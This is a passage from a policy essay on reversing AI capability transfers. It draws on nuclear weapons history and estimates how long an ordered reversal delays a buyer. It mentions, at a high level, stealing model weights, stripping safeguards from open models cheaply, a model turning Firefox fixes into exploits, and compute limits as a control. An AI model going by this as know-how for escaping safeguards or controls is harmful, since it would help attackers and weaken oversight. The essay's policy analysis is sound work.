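The estimate is rough because it rests on only eight problems, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The problems also gave quick, clear feedback, unlike a training run that takes three months and is too expensive to repeat, and the models did not have to choose which problem to work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final results, ignoring computing time, progress was much slower, with a doubling every 14.6 months.

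Models still seem weaker at choosing what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent agreement among humans. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with what researchers in the same fields went on to do, and the proposals fell well short of matching it. The agents were better at finding the general direction than at turning it into a concrete approach. Both studies use human choices as the standard, so a model would score lower for a good idea that nobody else had thought of. Even so, a company that loses its best researchers can't yet replace all of their judgement by buying access to a model.

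Commercial models can already replace the kind of skill that TasteVal measures, though. If a government takes a start-up's engineers away from the large buyer, the buyer can ask Opus 5.5 which experiment to run next. The buyer won't learn from the model which of the start-up's secret experiments failed, but can use it to find out faster. Restrictions on people will therefore cause shorter delays as models improve.

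Expertise may also become easier to steal if a model can learn it. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models on journals' decisions about which papers to publish. The trained models learned to judge research pitches in management, a task on which eleven leading models had barely beaten chance. Editors had never managed to write that judgement down, but their decisions contained enough of it for a model to learn. An AI company has similar records of which experiments its researchers chose, stopped and repeated. If it trained a model on them, some of its researchers' judgement would be in the weights, and anyone who copied the weights would have it permanently. It wouldn't fade with disuse the way people's skills do and nuclear weapons designers' skills may.

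An owner that keeps such a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This makes expertise easier to take back from a hosted model than from an engineer, who can't be made to forget it. Once the expertise is in a model that people can download, taking it back is nearly impossible.

At present the best research models are hosted rather than downloadable. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 come from Chinese developers that usually publish their models' weights, and Jaffe and Sherburn left both out of their trend because neither was at the frontier when it came out. But open models have tended to catch up within months. Once one of them can plan experiments as well as Opus 5.5 does now, a foreign buyer will be able to download the skill that a government is trying to withhold by keeping the buyer's former colleagues at home.

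## Have other dangerous technologies been rolled back?

A skill can also disappear without government suppression if the people who have it stop practising and then retire. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that even the skills needed to build nuclear weapons could be lost this way. Their argument, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, is probably the best case that the world could lose a dangerous technology after learning to build it.

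### The argument for uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons takes not only written knowledge but also judgement that nobody has managed to write down. Designers learn this judgement by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing how their designs perform in tests. If the work stops, the older designers retire and nobody takes their place. A government that gave up its weapons and tried to rebuild them fifty years later would still have the documents, but its scientists would have to acquire the judgement again, and there is no reason to expect this to be easier than it was the first time.

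The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they thought a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the test result. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

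The history of the bomb gives the argument some support. An early plan for the Los Alamos laboratory allowed for 38 scientists and assistants, but within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000, mostly because practical problems were much harder than the physicists had expected. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy and still took four years to make its own, slightly longer than the original project. Britain needed five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies but had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people. These cases fit Collins's finding that nobody he interviewed had built a TEA laser from written sources alone.

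MacKenzie and Spinardi admit weaknesses in their evidence. Many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress how much they learned from testing. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered. Most of the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons, and simpler ones may need less judgement. Nearly every country also had to produce nuclear material while designing its bomb, so the historical dates do not show how long the design would have taken if the material had been ready.

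A 1960s test at the Livermore weapons laboratory suggests the opposite. The laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they didn't have to build the bomb, which was much of the difficulty at Los Alamos.

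Even if the skill faded, later generations would know that a bomb was possible, and this knowledge alone can change what a government attempts. Many people in France thought only a superpower could build the bomb until Britain tested one in 1952. The paper adds that engineers could learn some of the necessary skills in the nuclear power industry, and that a group content with a crude weapon might not need all of them.

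They therefore claim less than the word "uninvention" suggests. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a country down without stopping it. If the country also had to produce new nuclear material, foreign intelligence agencies might notice before it finished. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a much larger system that also includes materials and institutions.

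### Fogbank

The United States tested part of this argument by accident when it needed more Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 submarine warhead. It had last made the material in the 1980s. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities.

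In 2000 the agency considered a substitute for Fogbank, but it was confident that it could make the material because it had done so before. Its staff reconstructed the process from historical records, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the staff discovered problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

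Los Alamos scientists later found that the old process had depended on an impurity in the ingredients, and that the original workers hadn't known it mattered. So interviewing every retired worker might not have solved the problem. AI training recipes could have similar gaps if a run succeeded partly because of an accident in the data that nobody noticed.

Lost know-how was only part of the problem with Fogbank, though. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing production. The rest paid for developing a substitute and keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay. The auditors also blamed an unrealistic construction schedule and the agency's failure to make full use of the pilot plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favours smaller nuclear arsenals, argued that poor planning had done at least as much damage as the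 loss of trained staff.

The agency did manage to make Fogbank again, and said in a statement published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that the new material was at least as good as the original. A rich government with some records, a surviving pilot plant and a strong reason to succeed recovered a process it had almost completely lost. A poorer country might have taken much longer or given up.

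### Libya gives up its programme

In December 2003 Libya announced that it had been secretly pursuing nuclear weapons and would stop. It had bought much of its technology from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme. Britain and the United States dismantled and removed what remained of the Libyan programme in 2004, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. Libya also handed over documents on weapon design, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, put them under seal outside the country.

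Libya is the clearest success among these cases. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) concluded that Libya could not design or manufacture nuclear weapon components. Libya had gone well beyond what its agreements required in letting inspectors see sites and interview people. The inspectors could also check Libya's account against shipping papers, payments, statements by members of the network and traces of uranium on equipment.

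Libya was also fairly easy to disarm because it had bought much more equipment than it had learned to use. It ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium, but never received their rotating parts. Its engineers had successfully tested a simpler model but had not completed any of the linked groups of machines that an enrichment plant needs. Removing the equipment therefore took away most of what Libya had. A country whose engineers had run a plant for ten years would have kept far more know-how.

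Even with this much cooperation, the inspectors couldn't establish everything. Libya at first left out its early dealings with Khan's network, which the inspectors learned about from members of the network in 2007. Two boxes of documents on other nuclear facilities had gaps in their numbering, which suggested that more boxes might exist. The IAEA calls a government's statement "consistent" with its findings when the evidence supports it, and "not inconsistent" when there is too little evidence to confirm it but nothing credible against it. It judged Libya's claim that it had never worked on a weapon design "not inconsistent". An auditor looking for copies of a deleted AI model would usually have to settle for a similarly weak finding.

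### The Tinner files

Khan's network stored much of its sensitive information electronically, including material on weapon design. Swiss investigators found some of it in files they had seized from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who had supplied the network and later worked for the CIA. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered officials to destroy everything they had seized from the family, including all copies.

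Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Swiss officials destroyed about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives. The IAEA supervised the destruction. Switzerland's president said the government wanted to keep the designs from terrorists, but a diplomat quoted in Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* suspected that it wanted to hide the Tinner family's work for Western intelligence agencies.

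Whatever the motive, the government failed to find every copy, even in its own offices. In December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case came across 39 forgotten binders in his office's archive, which included pages on how to build nuclear weapons. Police had copied the binders for the prosecutors in 2006, and staff had stored them there to save space. The Swiss parliament's oversight committees found in their *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010) that officials had also missed copies that reached the courts during appeals. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that the justice ministry eventually destroyed the binders' 58 weapons pages too.

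The Swiss government had even less control over copies abroad. In June 2008 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reported that the same advanced design had turned up on the network's computers in Bangkok and several other cities. The institute also thought the United States had probably received at least part of the Swiss files, though it acknowledged that the public record was unclear (ISIS 2008). In 2012, after a court convicted all three Tinners, Albright and Rietz warned that the family might still have secret designs.

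The destruction did eliminate evidence. The Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* confirms that none of the seized drives survived. Investigators might have used them to work out when the Tinners copied the designs and who else received them. In *Fall Tinner* (2009), the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence, judged the complete destruction disproportionate. It noted that the United States had proposed giving the weapon designs to a nuclear-armed state, which would have let Swiss prosecutors consult them, and that the Swiss cabinet never discussed the idea. A government that orders a company to delete a copied AI model could likewise lose evidence of who else received it if it doesn't first secure the access logs.

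### Files for a printed gun

The files for a 3D-printed gun are easier to use than a stolen nuclear bomb design, because they mainly require a printer rather than nuclear material. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, published files for a plastic pistol. Within days the US State Department told it to take them down while officials considered whether publishing them broke export rules. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies were circulating on file-sharing sites.

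Copies of the 3D-printed gun files remained after the original source disappeared, as they did when Meta tried to recall LLaMA. The State Department had authority over one publisher but no practical way to find everyone else who had the files. After years of lawsuits, American export rules have since 2021 generally required a licence to post such files online if a printer can use them directly. This may keep casual users from finding them.

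The 2013 pistol was crude, and most Americans who wanted a gun could easily buy a better one, so the immediate harm was probably small. But the files helped create a community of hobbyists who went on to share improved designs and teach one another how to make them. In countries where guns are hard to buy, that community may turn out to matter more than the original files.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay

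When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills abroad. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began paying former weapons scientists for civilian research in 1994. The US Department of Energy started a similar programme the same year.

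Because these programmes couldn't take back what the scientists knew, they tried to give them a reason to stay at home and use that knowledge for something else. In a 2005 study, Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea. Scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to consider it. This is encouraging, though the survey recorded only what people said they would consider, and the scientists who won grants may have had better prospects at home anyway.

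American auditors were more critical of the Energy Department's programme. In 2007 they examined 97 of its projects and found that more than half of the scientists it had paid claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Managers at several Russian institutes said the money helped them recruit young scientists, so the programme may have helped keep weapons institutes running.

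It is hard to know how many scientists would have left without the money. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where new nuclear programmes found their staff if they weren't recruiting unemployed Soviet weapons scientists. There was probably no mass departure, but even one expert can help a weapons programme. In 2011 the IAEA reported that a foreign specialist who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002.

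Grants could influence Soviet weapons scientists because many of them were poor and had few other offers. Leading AI researchers have plenty of well-paid offers, so a government would have to spend far more to keep them away from a particular company. Civilian work might also maintain their skills, since an AI researcher who moves from one company's chatbot to another's can keep using nearly all of them, while a physicist who moves from warheads to reactors stops using some of hers.

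### How far the comparison with AI holds

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs to build nuclear weapons, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in several fields, a great deal of money and somewhere to test. A weapon design is only one part of this long and expensive project. Model weights are closer to a finished product than to a design, because people can run them without the skill that went into making them. Adapting a model to a new task takes more skill than running it, though public guides and tools cover much of the work.

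A lack of tacit skill therefore does little to slow someone who only wants to run a stolen model. The Soviet and British teams spent years working out how to build a bomb from a description, but someone who has copied a model's weights can use them without any such stage.

The nuclear comparison applies better to improving the model or training its successor. That work still depends on judgement, so a buyer that keeps a start-up's files but loses its team could find that the records leave out something important, as the people trying to remake Fogbank did.

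But MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies only if practice stops nearly everywhere, which is much harder to imagine for AI. Nuclear weapons design belonged to a few state laboratories, and nobody could legally sell the product. AI research is a huge commercial activity in many countries, and the people who do it change employers and publish some of their methods. If one government closes a laboratory, researchers elsewhere will keep practising the same skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi worried that the civilian nuclear industry might preserve part of what weapons designers knew, and in AI most of the expertise is already in civilian companies.

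A worldwide halt would not make the skills fade in quite the same way either, because saved models could still help a new team after the people who built them had retired. The United States had no such help when it had to relearn how to make Fogbank.

Inspection is also harder for AI. Libya's centrifuges took up space, came from suppliers who kept records, and carried traces of uranium that a laboratory could analyse. A copied model gives inspectors nothing similar to look for. Only computing power is bulky and scarce enough to play the role that nuclear material plays in inspections.

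This also makes a holder's consent less reassuring for AI than it was in Libya. Libya's leaders had decided to cooperate, but if they had been lying, they would have had to hide warehouses of equipment from inspectors who could go almost anywhere. A company that falsely agreed to give up a model would only have to hide a few drives.

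## How much time does a reversal buy?

A hidden copy of a model loses value as other developers catch up, so a reversal sets back the company holding the copy by at most the time it would still have to wait, without the copy, for an equally good model. American judges use the same idea when they limit an injunction to the length of a head start. A short formula gives a rough estimate of the wait.

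### A formula for the wait

Suppose that training a model with a certain capability takes an amount of computing C today, and the buyer can afford only B. As methods and data improve, the amount needed falls. If it halves every h months, the buyer's wait in months is

wait = h × log₂(C ÷ B)

The logarithm is the number of times C must halve to reach B. If C is ten times B, it must halve about 3.3 times. At one halving every eight months, the buyer waits about 27 months.

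Now suppose the buyer acquires a start-up's training recipe, which cuts the computing needed to a quarter. That is two halvings at eight months each, so the recipe saves 16 months, and the buyer can train its model after about 11 months instead of 27. By month 16, other developers' methods are as good as the recipe was when it moved. If an order makes the buyer hand back the recipe in month 20, the government recovers none of the 16-month lead, because the buyer would have had equally good methods by then.

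The order could still buy some time if it also required the buyer to delete the model it trained in month 11. If the buyer really stopped using the recipe and everything built on it, the buyer would be without such a model until month 27, nearly seven months later.

The formula treats the buyer's budget as fixed, which is unrealistic for a large company. If the budget doubles every g months, the wait shrinks to log₂(C ÷ B) ÷ (1/h + 1/g). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models have grown about fourfold a year, or doubled roughly every six months. A buyer whose budget grew that fast would wait about 11 months instead of 27, and the recipe would be worth only seven months. A government can therefore make a reversal more valuable by also limiting the buyer's supply of chips.

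### How fast does the computing requirement fall?

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by the research organisation Epoch AI. The study gives a 95 percent confidence interval of five to 14 months, so the 27-month wait could be anywhere from 17 to 47 months. It covered only *pre-training*, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Developers have since made large gains from later stages, such as the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

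More recent estimates are mostly faster. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put the fall at about tenfold a year, or a halving every 3.6 months, once those later stages are included. At that rate, the wait drops from 27 months to 12, and the recipe saves seven months instead of 16. But the essay's 80 percent interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, and its author admits that the guess might change from day to day. The rate is hard to estimate because companies often don't disclose how much computing they used, and popular tests soon become too easy to track progress over many years.

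The formula needs the rate of catching up with the frontier, rather than the rate of advancing it, because the buyer is trying to reach a capability that somebody else already has. Catching up may be faster, since a follower knows that the capability is possible and can train on the leader's answers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned with AI risk, measured the catch-up rate directly. For each level of performance, it tracked the least computing any model had used to reach that level, and calculated how quickly this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a sixteenfold fall per year, and a weighted average gave about sixtyfold. Its overall estimate, which also takes account of earlier research, is twentyfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to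 two-hundredfold.

Two of Alibaba's models make this easier to believe. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a smaller Qwen3 model released about seven and a half months later. The newer model did better with roughly a tenth of the training computation, so Alibaba closed a gap as large as the one in the example above in that time. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it saves computation in training partly by using more to answer each question. A commenter also argued that recent models are more likely to have been trained with the tests in mind, which would make catching up look faster than it is.

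At the slow end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that the computing needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard fell only about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. The estimate comes from a public contest to reach that standard as fast as possible, in which all contestants use the same data and about the same model size. It leaves out better data and most of the gains from further training after pre-training, so the computing needed probably falls faster for a company that can use both.

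| Estimate | Fall in computing needed per year | Halving time | Wait if C is ten times B | Worth of a recipe that cuts the need to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models with fixed data | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 59 months | 35 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024, pre-training only | about 3-fold | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months | 7 months |
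| MIRI, catch-up, median | 16-fold | 2.9 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| MIRI, catch-up, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 4 months |

Which row applies depends partly on who received the technology. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some of the most important improvements bring larger efficiency gains the more computing a developer uses. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about six times as efficient as an older design in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A buyer with few chips would miss much of this gain and wait longer than the faster estimates imply. For a large technology company, a halving time of three or four months seems the most reasonable guess, but the exact number is too uncertain to plan an order around.

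### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

A buyer that only wants to use a capability can wait for someone to publish a good enough open-weight model instead of training its own. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore gives a second estimate of how much time a reversal gains, and it requires no guesses about anyone's computing budget.

In the newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to reach closed models' earlier scores. It put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found an average gap of four months, or eight index points, in the first months of 2026. Its October 2025 figure was three months.

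Other methods give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 tests and measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. The latest gap was four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or on very similar ones, which would make their models look better than they are. The private figure could be too high because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse.

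The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same kind of discrepancy when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model seemed about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind on a set of tests that CAISI had committed to before seeing any results and that included some non-public ones. Three months is therefore probably too low an estimate for most practical purposes, and six to eight may be closer.

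All these gaps are measured from a closed model's release, but companies have their best models before then, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that they could keep the most powerful ones for themselves or for selected customers. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and an open model matches it in October, the published gap is four months, but someone who stole the weights in January would have gained nine. The published gaps also show how long open models took to match older closed models, and today's best closed model could keep its lead for longer or lose it sooner.

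### Comparing the wait with the orders

Meta had owned Manus for four months when Beijing ordered the deal undone. Meta cut Manus off from its data systems after five months, and Manus announced that it was independent again after eight. HieFo had owned EMCORE's chip business for 20 months when the President ordered it to sell. Laser chips, which HieFo's purchase involved, don't improve as fast as language models, but the case shows how long the American procedure can take when nobody files for review at the start.

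Suppose each purchase had instead transferred a training recipe that needed only a quarter as much computing. The table shows how much of the buyer's lead could have been recovered, at most, by taking back the recipe at each date.

| When the recipe goes back | Halving every 8 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's order to Meta, after 4 months | 12 months | 3 months | None |
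| Meta's access cut-off, after 5 months | 11 months | 2 months | None |
| Manus's independence, after 8 months | 8 months | None | None |
| The order to HieFo, after 20 months | None | None | None |

Beijing acted quickly compared with the other cases, and under the older eight-month figure, its order could have recovered most of the lead. Under Epoch AI's newer best guess, most of the lead was gone before Meta cut off access. An order as slow as the one in the HieFo case would recover some of the lead only if progress were as slow as Gundlach's estimate or near the bottom of the other ranges. These estimates of what an order could recover are upper limits, because they assume the buyer stops using the recipe.

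Officials could act faster, but not by much under the present rules. A CFIUS review, an investigation and the President's decision can take 105 days in total. The three stages of China's review can take 105 working days, about five months, before any extension. A review that begins after a deal closes could alone use up most of a four-month lead.

### What the formula leaves out

How far a model lags behind the leaders depends on which ability is tested. In July 2026, British and American officials tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyberattack tasks. It scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A model that is close behind on general tests can evidently be much further behind at hacking. Results differ even within hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight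 Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short, separate tasks. But in a long attack on a simulated company network, which it had to carry out by itself, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. A government worried about one dangerous ability should therefore measure the delay for that ability.

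The best models also keep improving while the buyer catches up. Their score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a buyer that takes 12 months to reach today's level will still be well behind the leaders. If a government fears what a capability can do in anyone's hands, the buyer's arrival at today's level matters most. But if it mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival, it has to ask whether the transfer sped up the rival's whole programme.

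A transferred model can speed up its new owner's research. Suppose the buyer's researchers work 20 percent faster for ten months with the start-up's model. They get through twelve months of work, and they keep the extra two months of progress when the model goes back. *Keeping up with the GPTs* judged in April 2026 that such gains were noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected them to become so within a few years. If they do, the formula will increasingly underestimate what an early transfer is worth, and a late reversal order will recover even less of that value.

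The formula can also underestimate the time a reversal buys. A buyer that knows exactly what to do still has to find out which parts of the method work on its own systems and then carry out the training, which may take around three months. The formula includes none of this time. It would be most misleading for a small buyer with little experience, which might fail altogether.

### Are a few months worth having?

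Many people would conclude from these numbers that reversals are a waste of effort. If Meta would have had equally good agents by the autumn anyway, Beijing gained very little by frightening investors and holding two founders in the country. Short delays also seem less valuable when the technology is spreading anyway. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the performance of the best models within a year. If a government spends eight months recovering a capability, hobbyists may have it four months later.

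This argument is convincing when the worry is commercial, but much less so when someone could use a capability to do serious damage within days. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the source code but had not yet delivered them to users. An attacker with such a model needs only the short interval between a fix appearing and users installing it. If an order keeps the model from that attacker for three months, they cannot use it to exploit flaws whose fixes reach users in that time.

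In a six-week military standoff between two governments, it also matters a great deal whether one of them gets a tool for disabling power stations in the second week or three months later, when the standoff is over. The average pace of AI progress is almost irrelevant here.

For dangers that last longer, the value of a delay depends on whether anyone uses it to prepare. Suppose hospitals need nine months to repair a weakness that a new model can exploit, and they start today. If attackers get the model today, the hospitals are exposed for nine months, but a reversal that delays the attackers by five months reduces this to four. If the hospitals start repairs only after the first attack, they are exposed for nine months either way, and the reversal only changes when those months begin.

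## What follows for containing dangerous capabilities?

In AI policy, a *dangerous capability* is an ability that could help someone hurt a great many people. This is a different kind of harm from a company losing customers to a rival that copied its methods. The usual examples are help with biological weapons and large-scale hacking. A model has a dangerous capability in biology if it can guide someone with modest training past the steps where they would otherwise fail, and in hacking if it can find software flaws and break into many organisations with little human help.

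Some models can already do a good deal of this kind of hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Within weeks, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to a joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on competition with China (2026).

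### Why a partial reversal counts for less

If Meta had to give up half of what it learned from Manus, its agents would presumably lose part of their advantage, so even a partial reversal would achieve something for Beijing. Recovering part of a dangerous capability may achieve much less, because an attacker needs only one working copy.

Suppose ten organisations hold a model that could shut down a power grid. Nine are companies, each with a 0.1 percent chance of using it for an attack this year, and one is a criminal group with a 30 percent chance. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.7, or about 30.6 percent. If all nine companies obey a government order to delete their copies, nine of the ten copies are gone, but the chance of an attack falls only to 30 percent.

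Deleting nine copies does some good, since it leaves a thief nine fewer places to steal from. But the example is realistic in that the companies that obey a deletion order are ones few people were worried about.

### Stopping the transfer before it happens

Many people conclude that governments should concentrate on preventing any transfer of dangerous AI capabilities. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want states to keep "weaponizable AI capabilities" out of the hands of terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they do with nuclear material.

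For model weights, this requires security that can withstand foreign intelligence agencies. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways of stealing a model, including hacking the network and bribing staff, and sets out five levels of protection. A developer at the top level could stop most high-priority operations by the most capable states. According to the study, no company could reach that level yet, and getting there would probably take help from national-security agencies.

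For company purchases, containment means reviewing deals before they close and freezing integration until the review ends. The freeze delays approved deals by a few months, but it leaves very little to undo if officials refuse one.

A freeze is hard on start-ups that are running out of money, and their best engineers may leave rather than wait five months to learn who will employ them. It also has to come with a duty to file, or buyers like HieFo will skip the review. But a mistaken freeze can be lifted, while a leak of capability may be irreversible. The freeze is therefore worthwhile for the few start-ups whose models could do serious harm, but probably not for the thousands of others that buyers acquire.

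The main weakness of this position is that a developer may be able to build a capability without stealing it. Perfect security at every American company would not have stopped Z.AI from training a model on its own chips. It might have slowed Z.AI down, if the American agencies are right about how much Chinese developers rely on distillation.

China's government is now trying to prevent transfers out of China, too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export they would ban or restrict. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. The ministries would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, important infrastructure or core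 government work.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover putting restricted models on servers abroad, but not letting foreign customers use them through an API. They would also exempt technology that developers have already made public in papers or open-source releases.

The exemption is sensible, since no ministry could recall those files. But it means the draft does nothing about GLM-5.3, the Z.AI model that turned Firefox fixes into working attacks. The draft also leaves out programming interfaces, so it does not prevent distillation through them.

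The draft might still affect GLM-5.3's successors, because open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. If officials used it to hold back a model that was very good at hacking, they would prevent a release that no later order could undo. But they may well approve nearly everything. The proposed bans look designed to protect Chinese data, infrastructure and commercial advantage, and it isn't obvious that a danger to hospitals in other countries would be grounds for refusing a licence.

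### Keeping hold of something the recipient needs

A government that can't find a copied model may still be able to deprive its holder of the chips to run it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* favours this approach because computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Hosted access also lets someone outside the recipient's control cut off use of a model without having to search the recipient's drives.

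How much this restrains someone with a stolen model depends on what they want to do with it. To run a one-terabyte model, they need that much memory, plus some working space. A server with eight advanced chips of 192 gigabytes each has about 1.5 terabytes, so one server is enough. Suppose that server can run 100 hacking agents at once, and each chip rents for $3 an hour. Those 100 agents would cost $576 a day, which many criminal groups could afford. To run 50,000 agents, a group would need 500 servers, or 4,000 chips, at $288,000 a day. A cloud company would notice a customer on that scale, and a government could tell the company to close the account.

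Limits on computing power therefore help most against harms that need many copies of a model working at once. They do very little to stop a group that wants advice on growing a pathogen, because one server could easily handle a few weeks of questions. That group would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, so officials may get further by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to check what customers order.

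Even large users are much harder to cut off if they own their chips than if they rent computing. A manufacturer can refuse to sell them more chips, but the ones they already have keep working for years. A cloud provider can close an account the same day.

Small jobs on rented machines are hard to police, though. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.AI's newest model takes a few thousand dollars of computing power. At $3 an hour per chip, renting the eight-chip server for a week costs about $4,000, and an order of that size looks like any small company's. A criminal could place the order through a shell company or run the job on a hacked business's machines. Stripping the safeguards from a model small enough for consumer hardware, perhaps a year behind the best, doesn't require a server.

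Costs are also falling. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given score with a language model had been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Even at the slowest of these rates, the 50,000 agents that cost $288,000 a day this year would cost $32,000 a day next year.

A threshold that catches only dangerous users today will therefore miss some of them next year unless the US government keeps lowering it. If the government does lower it, it will have to monitor more and more people who have done nothing wrong. Many of them will be in countries that don't trust the United States to decide who may use computing power, and some of those countries will try to build their own chips.

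In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown point out that as the cost of reaching a given capability falls, more people can reach existing capabilities, but the developers who spend the most on computing can also reach new ones. These developers will therefore probably discover most dangerous capabilities first, some time before everyone else has them.

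### Using the delay to build defences

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an *adaptation buffer*. In her 2025 essay "Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse", she argues that as the computing power needed for a capability falls, governments could contain it only by controlling ever more people and machines, which would be unrealistic and authoritarian. She recommends that they instead treat the first model with a dangerous ability as a warning and prepare for a world in which almost anyone can have such a model.

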